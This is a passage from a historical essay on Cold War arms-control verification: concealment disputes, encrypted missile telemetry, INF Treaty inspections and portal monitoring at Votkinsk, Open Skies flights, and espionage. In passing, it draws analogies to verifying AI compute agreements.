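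Both descriptions could be true, since a shelter that protects a silo from snow also hides it from satellites. In early 1977 the United States reduced the size of the shelters by almost half while insisting that it had always complied. Moscow replied that they still obstructed its monitoring. In November 1978 Soviet negotiators added that the shelters made it harder to tell silos for the Minuteman III, which carried several warheads, from those for the Minuteman II, which carried one. The difference mattered because SALT II, which the two sides were then negotiating, would set a separate limit on missiles with several warheads. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the two sides agreed in SALT II not to cover silos with shelters that impeded verification. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner until 1976, thought the complaint about shelters was the only legitimate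 one the Soviets had made.

The main American complaint about concealment concerned a pattern that began in 1974, when the Soviet Union started hiding much more of its work on strategic weapons. At the special session of early 1975, the Americans gave three examples: concealment at missile test ranges, which they thought was connected with a new mobile missile; a cover over equipment at a range for testing missile defences; and covers over hull sections of missile submarines under construction. They admitted that none of this had yet prevented them from verifying the agreements, but they worried about what would happen if concealment kept growing.

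The Soviet side denied that concealment was growing or that any of the examples broke the agreements. It argued that the submarine covers were an established practice, which the agreements exempted, and that American shipyards used covers too. In April 1975 American analysts concluded that some of the practices had stopped and that concealment was no longer expanding. The United States closed the subject but warned that it would keep watching.

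Critics thought the settlement was too weak. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) pointed out that concealment could continue as long as it did not expand. It described canvas and planking over large parts of a submarine yard at Severomorsk, and argued that the exemption for existing practices had made the verification rules nearly worthless. The objection has some force. The American shelters eventually came down, but the official account does not mention the Soviets uncovering their submarines. However, satellites could count each submarine when it left the yard, which it had to do before it could threaten anyone. The covers did more to hide how the Soviets built submarines and, for a while, how many they were building than to hide how many they had.

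The side that changed its behaviour did not admit to a breach in any of these cases. The United States shrank and then abandoned shelters it said were lawful, and the Soviet Union removed a net it said was not a matter for the commission. Privacy probably helped, since each government could give way without having to defend its decision in public.

### Did the commission tolerate cheating?

Buchheim told the senators that every Soviet practice the United States had questioned had either stopped or, once more information came in, no longer caused concern. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, had written in Reader's Digest that the Soviets were violating the agreements repeatedly and flagrantly. Three of the disputed cases help show whose account was more accurate.

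The first involved the radar of the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile, and the ABM Treaty's ban on testing such equipment against long-range missiles. In 1973 and 1974 the United States detected signals suggesting that the radar was tracking missiles as they fell back towards a Soviet test range, and it raised the matter in February 1975. The Soviets replied that they had used the radar only for measurements at the range, which the United States had said in 1972 was permissible. The activity stopped within weeks, but according to the Heritage Foundation the Soviets had by then carried out more than a dozen tests, enough to collect the information they wanted. The US government held that they would have needed far more testing, of a different kind, to turn the SA-5 into a missile defence. The commission may have stopped a questionable programme early, though the Soviets kept what they had already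 learned from the tests.

The second case was the SS-19, a missile with about 50 percent more volume than the one it replaced. The Interim Agreement forbade the parties to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but did not define "heavy". The United States had proposed a definition, and when the Soviet Union rejected it, the Americans announced their own. The SS-19 went against the American definition but broke no agreed rule. Graybeal concluded that a statement by one side does not bind the other, and that silence in reply does not mean agreement. The commission could not fix this gap in the text by interpretation, and the two sides did not agree on a dividing line until SALT II.

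The third was a clear breach. As the Soviet Union put new missile submarines to sea, it had to dismantle older land-based launchers within four months, under procedures the commission had drawn up. By early 1976 it had fallen behind on 41 launchers. The Soviet side admitted this before the Americans could raise it, promised to finish by June and agreed to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until it had finished. Graybeal called this the only violation he knew of, and a CIA official at the hearing said there was no evidence that the Soviets had ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed. An article in the Washington Post accused Moscow of lying about when it had finished. The published transcript only partly addresses that charge because the government deleted several answers.

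The official record mostly supports the commission's defenders, but the officials who wrote it were also defending the agreements, and the government released it while asking the Senate to approve another one. The record also covers only what the United States had noticed. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* quotes the reconnaissance specialist Amrom Katz as saying, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden."

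The commission worked best when a problem was small, visible and easy for a government to fix, and when both sides wanted the agreement to last. Both also cared about appearing equal. Buchheim said that when Soviet conduct took up too much of the agenda, the Soviet side would find something for the Americans to defend. For instance, it asked about 177 obsolete American missile launchers that had been out of service since 1966. Most of them now belonged to private owners or to state and local governments, and the Americans responded with photographs and sale records.

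### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The radar was too large to hide, and from July 1983 the United States complained about it at every level up to the president. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward. This one stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory.

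Moscow answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, a purpose for which the treaty allowed large radars anywhere. The United States had relied on the same exemption in the 1970s, when the Soviets questioned a new American radar on Shemya Island in Alaska. A photograph does not show what a radar is for, so the Americans argued from its design. *National Security Decision Directive 313*, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, contains the American instructions for the 1988 treaty review. It notes that the radar's face was tilted to watch the horizon, where missiles first appear, instead of the sky above. The radar would detect few satellites, and the Soviet Union had other radars that could track them better. It also filled a major gap in Soviet missile-warning coverage.

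By 1988 the Soviets had slowed construction of the radar. The Americans wanted them to demolish the buildings and blow up the foundations, not just remove the equipment, and refused to give up American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England in exchange. The quiet methods of the 1970s may have failed here partly because blowing up an almost finished radar would be an admission of wrongdoing, whereas a government could take down a net without comment.

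The commission was also in decline. Everard argues that the first Reagan administration heavily played down its role and failed to use it to resolve complaints. By 1988 the US government wanted to skip the second of that year's two required sessions, and it instructed its delegates to avoid technical discussion and reject any wording that suggested the treaty was working effectively. President Reagan had been promoting a large missile-defence research programme since 1983, and his officials no longer thought mutual vulnerability, the idea behind the treaty, was a sound basis for long-term security. An administration with those views had less reason than its predecessors to settle the matter quietly.

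The two governments had never agreed on what should follow if one saw a violation and the other would not correct it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)* explains that either party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Apart from withdrawal and talks in Geneva, the treaty offered no specific response. The Americans therefore relied on general international law and threatened to declare a "material breach", a violation serious enough to justify a response. They also said they could conclude no new treaty on strategic arms while the radar stood.

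In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar. The following month its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the radar had violated the treaty. It is hard to say how much American pressure contributed to the decision, since Mikhail Gorbachev's government was by then making concessions on many matters and wanted a strategic arms treaty for its own reasons.

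American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar years before it could operate, and sharper pictures would have changed little. Even access on the ground did not settle a similar dispute over missile-defence radars at Gomel. American officials visited the site in December 1987, saw equipment that was not operational, and continued to call its presence a violation. A state that cannot see whether its rival is cheating needs better sensors or more help from the rival. In both disputes, the United States could see what it was complaining about but lacked an agreed reading of the rule and an agreed response to a breach.

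### Coded signals from missile tests

A missile's telemetry includes its acceleration, its fuel flow and the pressure inside its engines. A foreign antenna can record the signal, and some of the most useful results need only simple physics. An onboard accelerometer measures the engine's thrust divided by the missile's mass. If an upper stage produces 100,000 newtons of thrust and the accelerometer reads 20 metres per second squared, the stage and its load weigh 5,000 kilograms. If the reading then jumps to 25 while the thrust stays the same, the mass has fallen to 4,000 kilograms, and the missile has probably just released a one-tonne object.

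SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, made such calculations more important. According to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, it limited the "throw-weight" of some missiles, meaning the combined weight of the warheads, the mechanism that releases them and any devices for confusing defences. It also limited how many warheads a missile could practise releasing in a test. A satellite photograph of a silo does not show any of this. Analysts could also use telemetry to judge how a missile might be modified. According to an account that the Heritage Foundation took from Laird, American analysts decoded signals from the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile, and inferred that it had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. If the Soviets replaced the ballast with fuel, the missile might reach the United States. Officials replied that nobody had seen the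 Soviets make such a change, and that the United States would detect the long-range tests it required.

The Soviet Union was encrypting some of these signals. Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, wanted SALT II to ban the practice, but the Soviets refused. The negotiators agreed on a compromise that let each side transmit its telemetry however it liked, including in encrypted form, as long as it did not deliberately deny telemetry to the other side when this impeded verification of the treaty.

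The two sides never wrote down how much encryption would be too much. In December 1978 Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state, tried to settle at least one example with Andrei Gromyko, his Soviet counterpart. He said that heavy encryption like that used in the Soviet missile test of 29 July would impede verification even under the wording Moscow preferred. Vance reported in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* that Gromyko did not contradict him. Under Graybeal's rule that silence is not agreement, this was weak evidence that Gromyko agreed. That month the Soviet Union encrypted data from a test of the SS-18, its heaviest missile, according to the trade-press report *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*. The report adds that the United States had already raised encryption in the commission, but the official account of 1979 lists it among the matters that Washington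 had not raised.

To show that encryption impeded verification, the United States would have had to say which measurements it was missing and why it could not get them another way. This would have told the Soviet Union which signals the Americans could intercept, and which to encrypt next. Graybeal expected telemetry to be among the most dangerous subjects for the commission and warned of a "slippery slope" towards revealing sources. He still preferred the vague wording, because a precise list of protected measurements would have revealed the same secrets and left the Soviet Union free to encrypt everything not on the list. An insider interviewed in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* was more critical, saying that the American side "gave in to a 'Catch 22'".

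American officials also disagreed about how much telemetry they needed. When Washington warned Moscow to stop encoding test data, some complained that Turner was exaggerating its importance, according to the press report *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*. If the monitoring side could not agree on what it needed, the encrypting side could always claim to have left enough data unencrypted. A rule that allowed an AI data centre to encrypt its traffic unless this impeded verification would have the same problem.

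The Senate never approved SALT II, though both governments said they would respect its limits. The Soviets continued to encrypt missile telemetry. According to a list of alleged violations in the Congressional Record, they encrypted 95 to 100 percent of the telemetry from some missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that encryption was among the violations President Reagan cited when he abandoned the treaty's limits in 1986. The Americans had easily detected the encryption, but they could not read the encrypted data, and the two sides had not agreed on when encryption became a breach.

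START I, the strategic arms treaty of 1991, replaced this judgement with a simpler rule. Each side had to broadcast all the telemetry from every test flight of a long-range missile. It could not encrypt or jam the signal, beam it so narrowly that others could not receive it, or store the data in a capsule for recovery after landing. A limited number of flights each year were exempt. After a test, the side that flew the missile also gave the other a recording of the telemetry, with information to help interpret it.

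Under this rule, the watching side no longer had to show that encryption had done any harm. Outside the exceptions, an encrypted signal was a violation whatever it contained, so a government could complain without revealing what it needed to know. Sharing recordings went further, because each side now gave the other telemetry that it would otherwise have had to intercept. This was a cooperative measure, but each side could still check the recordings against what its own antennas had picked up.

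New START, which ran from 2011 to 2026, kept a smaller version of the telemetry exchange. The United States and Russia shared telemetry from equal numbers of launches, up to five a year, and each side chose which of its own launches to share. The treaty did not limit throw-weight, so neither side needed telemetry to check the central limits. It also contained no general ban on encryption.

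## What did the INF Treaty and Open Skies add?

The 1972 agreements relied on the fact that missile silos cannot move. In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a three-warhead missile with a range of 5,000 kilometres that crews could drive from place to place and hide. A satellite photograph of an SS-20 base showed only what was in the open when the satellite passed. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy these missiles in the 1987 INF Treaty, they kept the 1972 satellite clauses but no longer relied on them alone.

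Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, or INF Treaty, on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, including cruise missiles, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. A complete ban is in one way easier to check than a ceiling, because once the ban has taken full effect, a single missile proves a violation, while proving that a country has exceeded a ceiling requires counting all its missiles.

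Soviet negotiators, who had resisted on-site inspection for most of the Cold War, accepted it in principle around the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. The United States had asked for inspections for decades, but it then set limits to protect its own factories. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which sent the treaty to the Senate, explains that inspectors could not enter missile factories because the United States insisted on excluding them for national security reasons.

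### Declared missiles and open roofs

Under the INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987), each side declared its own missiles and launchers, whereas in 1972 each had relied on its own count of the other's launchers. A memorandum listed, as of 1 November 1987, every missile and launcher the treaty covered, with their locations and technical details, and included diagrams and photographs of the sites. The parties updated the figures 30 days after the treaty took effect and then every six months.

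The INF Treaty required each country to keep its intermediate-range missiles at declared sites, or in transit between them, until they were destroyed. A transit could last no more than 25 days, and the owner had to report the route within 48 hours of its end, including the missile's location at least once every four days. These rules simplified satellite monitoring. Analysts did not need to know how many SS-20s existed, because any SS-20 seen at an undeclared site was a violation unless the Soviet Union reported that it had been in transit.

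Article XII of the INF Treaty repeated the duty not to interfere with national technical means but changed the rule on concealment. It dropped the word "deliberate" from the 1972 wording, so a government making a complaint no longer had to show the other side's intent. It also replaced the exception for existing construction practices with one that allowed the parties to cover missiles within their deployment areas as part of normal training, maintenance and operations. The new exception explicitly included shelters against the weather, which the two sides had argued about in the 1970s.

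The treaty also required each side to help the other's satellites. The Soviet Union had another road-mobile missile, the SS-25, whose intercontinental range put it outside the ban. Inspectors could visit an SS-25 base only if it had once housed SS-20s, and the Americans worried that the Soviets might hide SS-20s in the launcher shelters at the other bases. Article XII therefore let a party request a display at one base for such long-range missiles. Within six hours of the request, the other side had to open the roofs of all the launcher shelters and bring out the missiles on their launchers, uncovered. It had to leave them there until twelve hours after the request, which gave satellites at least six hours to photograph them.

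Each party could make six requests a year. The right lasted for three years at most, and would end sooner if a treaty on strategic arms took effect. It applied to both parties, but the United States had no bases of this kind, so only the Soviet Union had roofs to open.

The displays let the Americans check a closed base without sending anyone there, but they could not rule out cheating. Article XII did not forbid the Soviets from moving launchers during the six hours of warning, so a crew might have driven a hidden SS-20 away before the roofs opened. That would have been risky, because a satellite might have seen the launcher on the road. The displays probably did more to make a large hidden force of missiles impractical than to catch a single one.

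Inspections at the declared missile bases left the host less time to hide things. Inspectors gave 16 hours' notice before landing in the country, but waited at least four hours after arriving to name the site they would inspect. The host then had one hour to stop any missile or launcher covered by the treaty from leaving the site, and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Each side could make up to 20 of these short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185.

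The inspectors could look inside any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold an item the treaty covered, but the inspection rules protected the host's other secrets. The host examined the inspectors' equipment on arrival to make sure it had no functions unrelated to the treaty. Escorts took any photographs at the site, using the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print.

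Inspectors got closest to the missiles just before they were destroyed. Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, describes in *The INF Treaty* the first time Americans watched the Soviets eliminate an SS-20, in August 1988 at the Kapustin Yar test range. He recalls that the Soviets had opened both ends of the canister so that his team could measure the missile, and that several inspectors climbed inside the canister to stay dry when it started to rain.

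### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The hardest verification problem was at the Soviet Union's Votkinsk Machine Building Plant. The plant had assembled SS-20 missiles, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling SS-25s, which it allowed. The two missiles' first stages (the rocket sections that fire at launch) looked much alike. The missiles also left the plant in canisters of similar size and weight, on similar railcars. Satellite photographs of a railcar leaving Votkinsk could not show which missile was inside.

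The INF Treaty let the Soviet Union keep making one missile stage that looked like a stage of a banned missile, provided the two were not interchangeable. In return, the Americans could watch the factory's gates for up to thirteen years. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official history, describes this arrangement, under which up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched it day and night. They could patrol its perimeter but not enter.

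The Soviets had to send anything big enough to hold an SS-20, or its longest stage, out through a single gate with no more than one road and one rail line. The plant could have two other exits, and sensors monitored those. Before a large, heavy shipment reached the gate, the Soviets declared whether it contained a missile, and what happened next depended on its size and on that declaration:

- If the vehicle was too small or too light to carry an SS-20 or its longest stage, it could leave once the inspectors had measured or weighed it.
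- If it was large and heavy enough but the Soviets said it held no such missile, the inspectors could look inside. The Soviets had to show that any large container or covered object was not a banned missile or stage.
- If the Soviets said it did hold a missile, the inspectors could weigh and measure the canister and make an image of its contents from outside.

The inspectors could tell the missiles apart by the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. To measure the stage through the canister wall, the Americans built CargoScan, an X-ray machine that scanned the railcar as a cable pulled it past. Eight times a year the inspectors could also choose a canister and have its front end opened, though the missile had to stay inside. The Soviets could not know in advance which canister the Americans would choose, so they risked discovery if they put an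 SS-20 in any of them.

Monitoring the gate let the Americans reliably check whether the objects leaving the plant were banned, without showing them how the Soviets made the permitted ones. It also showed them how many missiles of SS-25 size were coming out, which was useful to know even though the treaty did not limit them. It could not reveal a secret factory elsewhere. According to the official history published by the Federation of American Scientists, inspections covered a set area for a set time, while the two sides used national technical means to watch every kind of activity under the treaty.

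The United States had no factory in the same position, but the Soviet Union wanted an equal right to inspect. It got the right to inspect Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until June 1987. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the plant was the only American defence plant that Soviet personnel ever inspected continuously. The Soviet inspectors in Utah had apartments with a swimming pool and a tennis court. The American inspectors at Votkinsk lived on about two and a half acres and needed permission to go out, which they had to request a day ahead and often did not get.

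The X-ray machine caused the worst dispute. It was not in place until January 1990, a year and a half after the inspectors arrived, and the Soviets then raised concerns about radiation safety, the storage of its recordings and the procedures for running it. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. The two sides agreed to keep the missile in a building in the American compound, where the Americans watched it constantly, while their governments considered the matter. On 9 March the Soviets removed the missile after letting the inspectors look inside its canister. They sent out two more missiles the same day, which the Americans measured by hand but could not scan.

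James Baker, the American secretary of state, protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Teams of experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the machine. It was scanning railcars by the end of March, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States could make its case without revealing secrets, which it could not do in the disputes over encrypted telemetry, because it could point to a right written in the treaty and to three particular railcars.

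Gate monitoring under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, when its thirteen-year term ran out. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under START I. START did not allow X-ray imaging, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The monitors still measured and looked into each canister, and they recorded a unique identifier inscribed on each SS-25 missile and on its successor, the SS-27.

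### Flights by consent

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 revived Eisenhower's 1955 idea of mutual aerial photography and extended it to Canada and much of Europe. Unlike the INF Treaty, it limited no weapons. Its members agreed to let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their whole territory and take pictures. The flights could help them check other arms agreements or calm a crisis. The treaty took effect in 2002.

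The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) sets two quotas for each member. The passive quota is the number of flights it must accept in a year. The active quota is the number it may make over other members, which cannot exceed its passive quota. No single country can use more than half of another's passive quota. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Spain's passive quota was four, so no country could fly over it more than twice a year.

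The observing country had to announce its visit at least 72 hours before arriving and present its route, normally at least 24 hours before the flight. The host then had four hours to accept the route or suggest changes. It could ask for changes because of bad weather, an unusable airfield or a breach of the treaty's flight rules, but not to keep any part of its territory out of view. Military ranges and other restricted airspace were also open. The observing country could not circle over a single point and had to finish within 96 hours of its scheduled arrival.

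Members also agreed that the aircraft could carry only ordinary cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and radar, all of types that any member could buy. Their ground resolution, the smallest distance at which two objects on the ground still appear separate, could be no finer than 30 centimetres for photographs and video, 50 centimetres for infrared and 3 metres for radar. The treaty banned equipment for intercepting signals.

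The host could check the sensors for itself. Every member could take part in certifying each type of aircraft and its sensors. The host could inspect the plane before a flight and have two monitors and an interpreter on board during it, plus another monitor at each sensor control station. On the way in and out, the sensors stayed behind covers that could be removed only from outside the plane. The host could also insist on supplying the aircraft, in which case the visitors inspected the sensors and sent their own people on the flight.

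The crew could not transmit pictures during the flight. Both sides watched the film being sealed, and if one side developed it, the other could send officials to monitor. The host received a copy, and any other member could request one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* points out that this let countries without satellites take part in observation.

The advantage of the Open Skies flights was that governments could show each other the pictures. The agreed resolution was good enough to show military vehicles, and everyone knew it in advance, so sharing a picture revealed nothing about the camera. The United States' own satellites already took sharper pictures than Open Skies allowed, and later even commercial satellites could.

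Under the 1972 bargain, each side promised not to interfere with satellites that the other would not describe, and neither asked permission before taking a picture. Under Open Skies, the photographed country knew when the plane was coming, where it would fly and what its cameras could see, and it received the results. In exchange, it let foreign aircraft into its airspace, which no clause on national technical means had required. A certified sensor in an AI chip would be closer to an Open Skies camera than to a reconnaissance satellite.

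Agreed flights were easier to accept because they were predictable, but this also limited what they could reveal. Three days' warning is enough to move or cover a few vehicles, though not to hide a new airfield or an army gathering near a border. The flights were also easier to obstruct than satellites, since a host could dispute a route, while stopping a satellite would have meant jamming or attacking it.

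### How the agreements ended

Russia and other former Soviet republics inherited the Soviet Union's obligations under the INF Treaty. From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range, which Russia denied. The right to inspect had ended more than ten years earlier, and the two sides again relied on national technical means. The monitors at Votkinsk would probably not have helped, because they had been checking for ballistic missiles at one plant.

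President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, citing Russian non-compliance as a key reason. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019 and the treaty ended six months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The treaty's bans on interfering with satellites and on concealment ended with it.

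Open Skies broke down over access and the sharing of pictures. When the United States decided to leave in May 2020, it complained that Russia was preventing American flights over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and using the treaty as "a tool of intimidation and threat" (The Moscow Times, 2020). More precisely, Russia had limited any flight over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres since 2014. The treaty's commission could do little because it acted by consensus, so any member could block a decision.

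The American withdrawal took effect that November. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass pictures of its territory to the United States, did not get the guarantee it wanted, and left in December 2021. Image sharing had made the treaty attractive to smaller countries, but it had become a reason for Russia to leave. The treaty still binds the other members but no longer covers the two largest military powers that had joined it.

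New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, also protected national technical means and banned concealment that impeded verification. Its inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

### What legal protection is left?

Two older treaties on nuclear explosions still bind the United States and Russia not to interfere with each other's national technical means. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 forbids underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 sets similar limits on explosions for civilian purposes, such as digging canals. Both took effect in December 1990. The 1974 treaty renews every five years unless one side gives notice, and neither side is publicly known to have done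 so.

The test ban also shows how long it can take governments to trust measurements made from a distance. The United States did not ratify it until each country had measured a nuclear test at the other's test site. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) describes how American monitors buried a cable near a Soviet device and recorded how fast the explosion crushed the cable. From that speed and their knowledge of the local rock, they accurately estimated the explosion's power. The experts then agreed on additional verification measures, and the United States ratified the treaty.

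These two treaties protect only the sensors that a party uses to check the limits on explosions, chiefly seismometers and the satellites that watch test sites. A government that jammed a satellite only while it was photographing missile silos could argue that it had broken neither treaty. That argument would be much weaker if the government permanently damaged the satellite, because the satellite could no longer watch test sites either. The test ban has no rule against concealment. The Outer Space Treaty's general principle of non-interference also still applies, but that treaty does not mention verification. China has joined the Outer Space Treaty but is not a party to Open Skies or to any of the agreements with Russia described here.

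Even at its strongest, the non-interference duty left some conduct unsettled. In early 2020, with New START in force, the head of the US Space Force complained that two Russian satellites were following an American reconnaissance satellite. Following a satellite does not obviously interfere with it, but it could be preparation for an attack, and none of the treaties set a minimum distance. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile. This did not break the clause, but it showed that Russia could do the same to an American satellite. New START expired only months ago, so it is too early to tell how much the two countries' restraint depended on the treaty and how much on each having satellites to lose.

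## Did protected monitoring reduce spying?

Proposals for agreed monitoring of AI rest partly on the hope that a state that can lawfully monitor its rival will have less reason to spy on it. Cold War history gives this hope only limited support. The United States stopped flying spy planes over the Soviet Union twelve years before the 1972 agreements protected its satellites, and both countries ran ambitious spying operations while those agreements were in force.

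Herbert Scoville, a former senior CIA official, made the hopeful case two years after the agreements in *The Role of Technology in Covert Intelligence Collection* (1974). He argued that other states now accepted satellites as legal and therefore did not find them provocative. He also thought governments could learn so much from satellites that they had less justification for riskier methods. If he was right, the two sides should have made fewer dangerous intrusions and relied less on agents and hidden listening devices. Later supporters of protected monitoring add that it made both governments calmer.

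### Spy flights

The U-2 began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956. The Soviets could track it by radar but could not reach it with their defences, and for four years their leaders made no public protest because they did not want to admit that they could not stop the flights. The flights were risky because, as Scoville pointed out, it is hard to tell whether an aircraft is carrying a camera or a bomb. They also covered little ground. Scoville estimated that the U-2 made about thirty flights, each photographing a strip no more than 100 miles wide and 500 miles long. When Americans began to fear in 1959 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, U-2s searched for launch sites and found none, but they had seen too little of the country for the result to be reassuring.

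American overflights of the Soviet Union ended when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960. Satellites took over within months, and by the end of 1961 their pictures had led officials to dismiss the supposed missile gap. Satellites therefore replaced the most provocative form of American reconnaissance more than ten years before the agreements of 1972, so the agreements cannot have caused that change.

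The United States kept using spy planes elsewhere even after it had satellites. U-2 photographs revealed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A commander could send a plane to a particular place at short notice and have sharp pictures within hours of its return, which the film-dropping satellites could not match.

Aircraft and ships also continued to operate close to Soviet borders, mainly to record the signals of air-defence radars. Scoville explains that aircraft often flew towards the coast as if about to cross it, to make sure that the radars were switched on. Soviet forces shot down an American RB-47 on such a mission in 1960, and North Korea seized the intelligence ship Pueblo in 1968. In 1974 Scoville was still complaining that there were probably far more of these missions than military need could justify.

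The 1972 agreements did not restrict surveillance flights near a rival's coast, and these flights continued long after the Cold War. Chesterman (2006), a legal study of intelligence gathering, describes how an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 nautical miles from Hainan in April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew had to land at a Chinese airfield. China and the United States had no agreement protecting each other's satellites, so the collision is not evidence of whether the Soviet-American clauses reduced spying. It shows that a country with excellent satellites may still want to fly close to a rival's coast.

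### What satellites could not show

The evidence for Scoville's view is strongest on the things satellites did well. He wrote that governments no longer needed agents to find out where troops and missiles were or whether a shipyard was building submarines. He also thought spies had become less useful for studying new weapons, because even a spy who saw one might need scientific instruments to learn anything important. Three operations from the following years suggest he underestimated what people and hidden devices could still provide.

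In the summer of 1972, soon after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the agreements, the American submarine USS Halibut was listening to a Soviet communications cable at the bottom of the Sea of Okhotsk. *How Secret Underwater Wiretapping Helped End the Cold War* (Blitz 2017) describes Navy divers working from the submarine at a depth of about 400 feet, a few miles from the Soviet coast, in an operation codenamed Ivy Bells. A satellite could photograph military bases in the region but could not intercept the messages sent between them by cable. Scoville noted that governments often preferred land lines because radio was easier to intercept from a distance.

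The tap lasted until Ronald Pelton, a former National Security Agency employee, sold its secret to the Soviet Union. *Super-Secret Work Revealed* (Tyler and Woodward, 1986) reports that he pointed out the tap's location on a map when he first met Soviet officials in January 1980. In 1981 American satellites photographed Soviet warships and a salvage vessel anchored over the cable, according to *The Mission Behind Operation Ivy Bells and How It Was Discovered*. A second American submarine went to retrieve the device and found it gone. *Experts say Soviets learned nothing new from NBC show*, a 1986 Associated Press report in The Washington Times, says that American submarines had by then been gathering intelligence in Soviet waters for 25 years.

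Adolf Tolkachev, an electronics engineer at a military research institute in Moscow, first approached the CIA in January 1977. According to *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), the agency took more than a year to respond because it suspected a Soviet trap and because Cyrus Vance was about to visit Moscow on behalf of a new administration that wanted no embarrassing incidents. In this case, diplomacy restrained espionage only for a while. A CIA officer met Tolkachev on New Year's Day 1979, less than six months before the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, and took away 91 pages of notes.

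The notes contained formulas, circuit details and extracts from official documents on the radars and weapons systems of Soviet aircraft. That March, an American military official wrote that technical collection would not provide such details "for many years, if ever". Military analysts said the material had saved them up to five years of research and development. Soviet authorities executed Tolkachev in 1986. His institute resembles an AI laboratory more closely than a missile field does, because the Americans wanted to learn about the design work inside it.

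The Soviet Union was meanwhile reading what American diplomats typed. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki 2012), a history published by the National Security Agency, describes bugs that the agency found in 16 electric typewriters from the American embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. Each typewriter printed with a metal ball, which a set of small arms turned to the right character. The Soviets fitted the arms with magnets and hid sensors in a metal bar beside them. The sensors detected which arms moved, and that combination identified most characters. The device stored up to eight characters at a time, then sent them to a nearby listening post in a short radio burst.

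The first of the bugged typewriters reached Moscow in 1976 and the last in 1984. The Soviets produced five versions of the bug over that time, so they clearly remained interested. American investigators could not establish how much information the Soviets had obtained from the typewriters, partly because the State Department routinely destroyed the records that would have shown who used them. The Soviets also planted listening devices throughout a new embassy building, which the Americans began constructing in 1979 and eventually rejected.

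None of these operations was mainly a way to count missile launchers, the task for which the 1972 agreements most relied on satellites. They are therefore compatible with a narrower version of Scoville's claim, that satellites reduced the need for spies to report things visible from above. But they are strong evidence that protected satellites did not reduce the demand for secrets in general.

Satellites sometimes made covert sources more useful. The American official who praised Tolkachev's material also noted that it agreed fully with what photographs and intercepted communications had already shown, which gave the CIA reason to trust the rest. Satellites also gave the Americans the first sign that they had lost the cable tap. Better lawful monitoring can help a state decide where to spy and whether to believe what its spies report.

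### Inspectors as possible spies

Inspection might have replaced some of this espionage, since inspectors can go where satellites cannot see, but the side being inspected feared that the inspectors would be spies. This fear led the Soviets to refuse inspections for decades, and the Americans shared it by the time of the INF Treaty. The treaty therefore provided for escorts and equipment checks, and limited where inspectors could look.

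The limits on what inspectors could see made inspection acceptable, but also kept it from replacing much espionage. Inspectors who saw only what they needed to identify a banned missile could not learn a radar's design or a government's negotiating position. The CIA would still have needed an agent like Tolkachev to learn how Soviet radars worked, however many inspectors were stationed outside the Votkinsk missile plant.

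### Were the two governments calmer?

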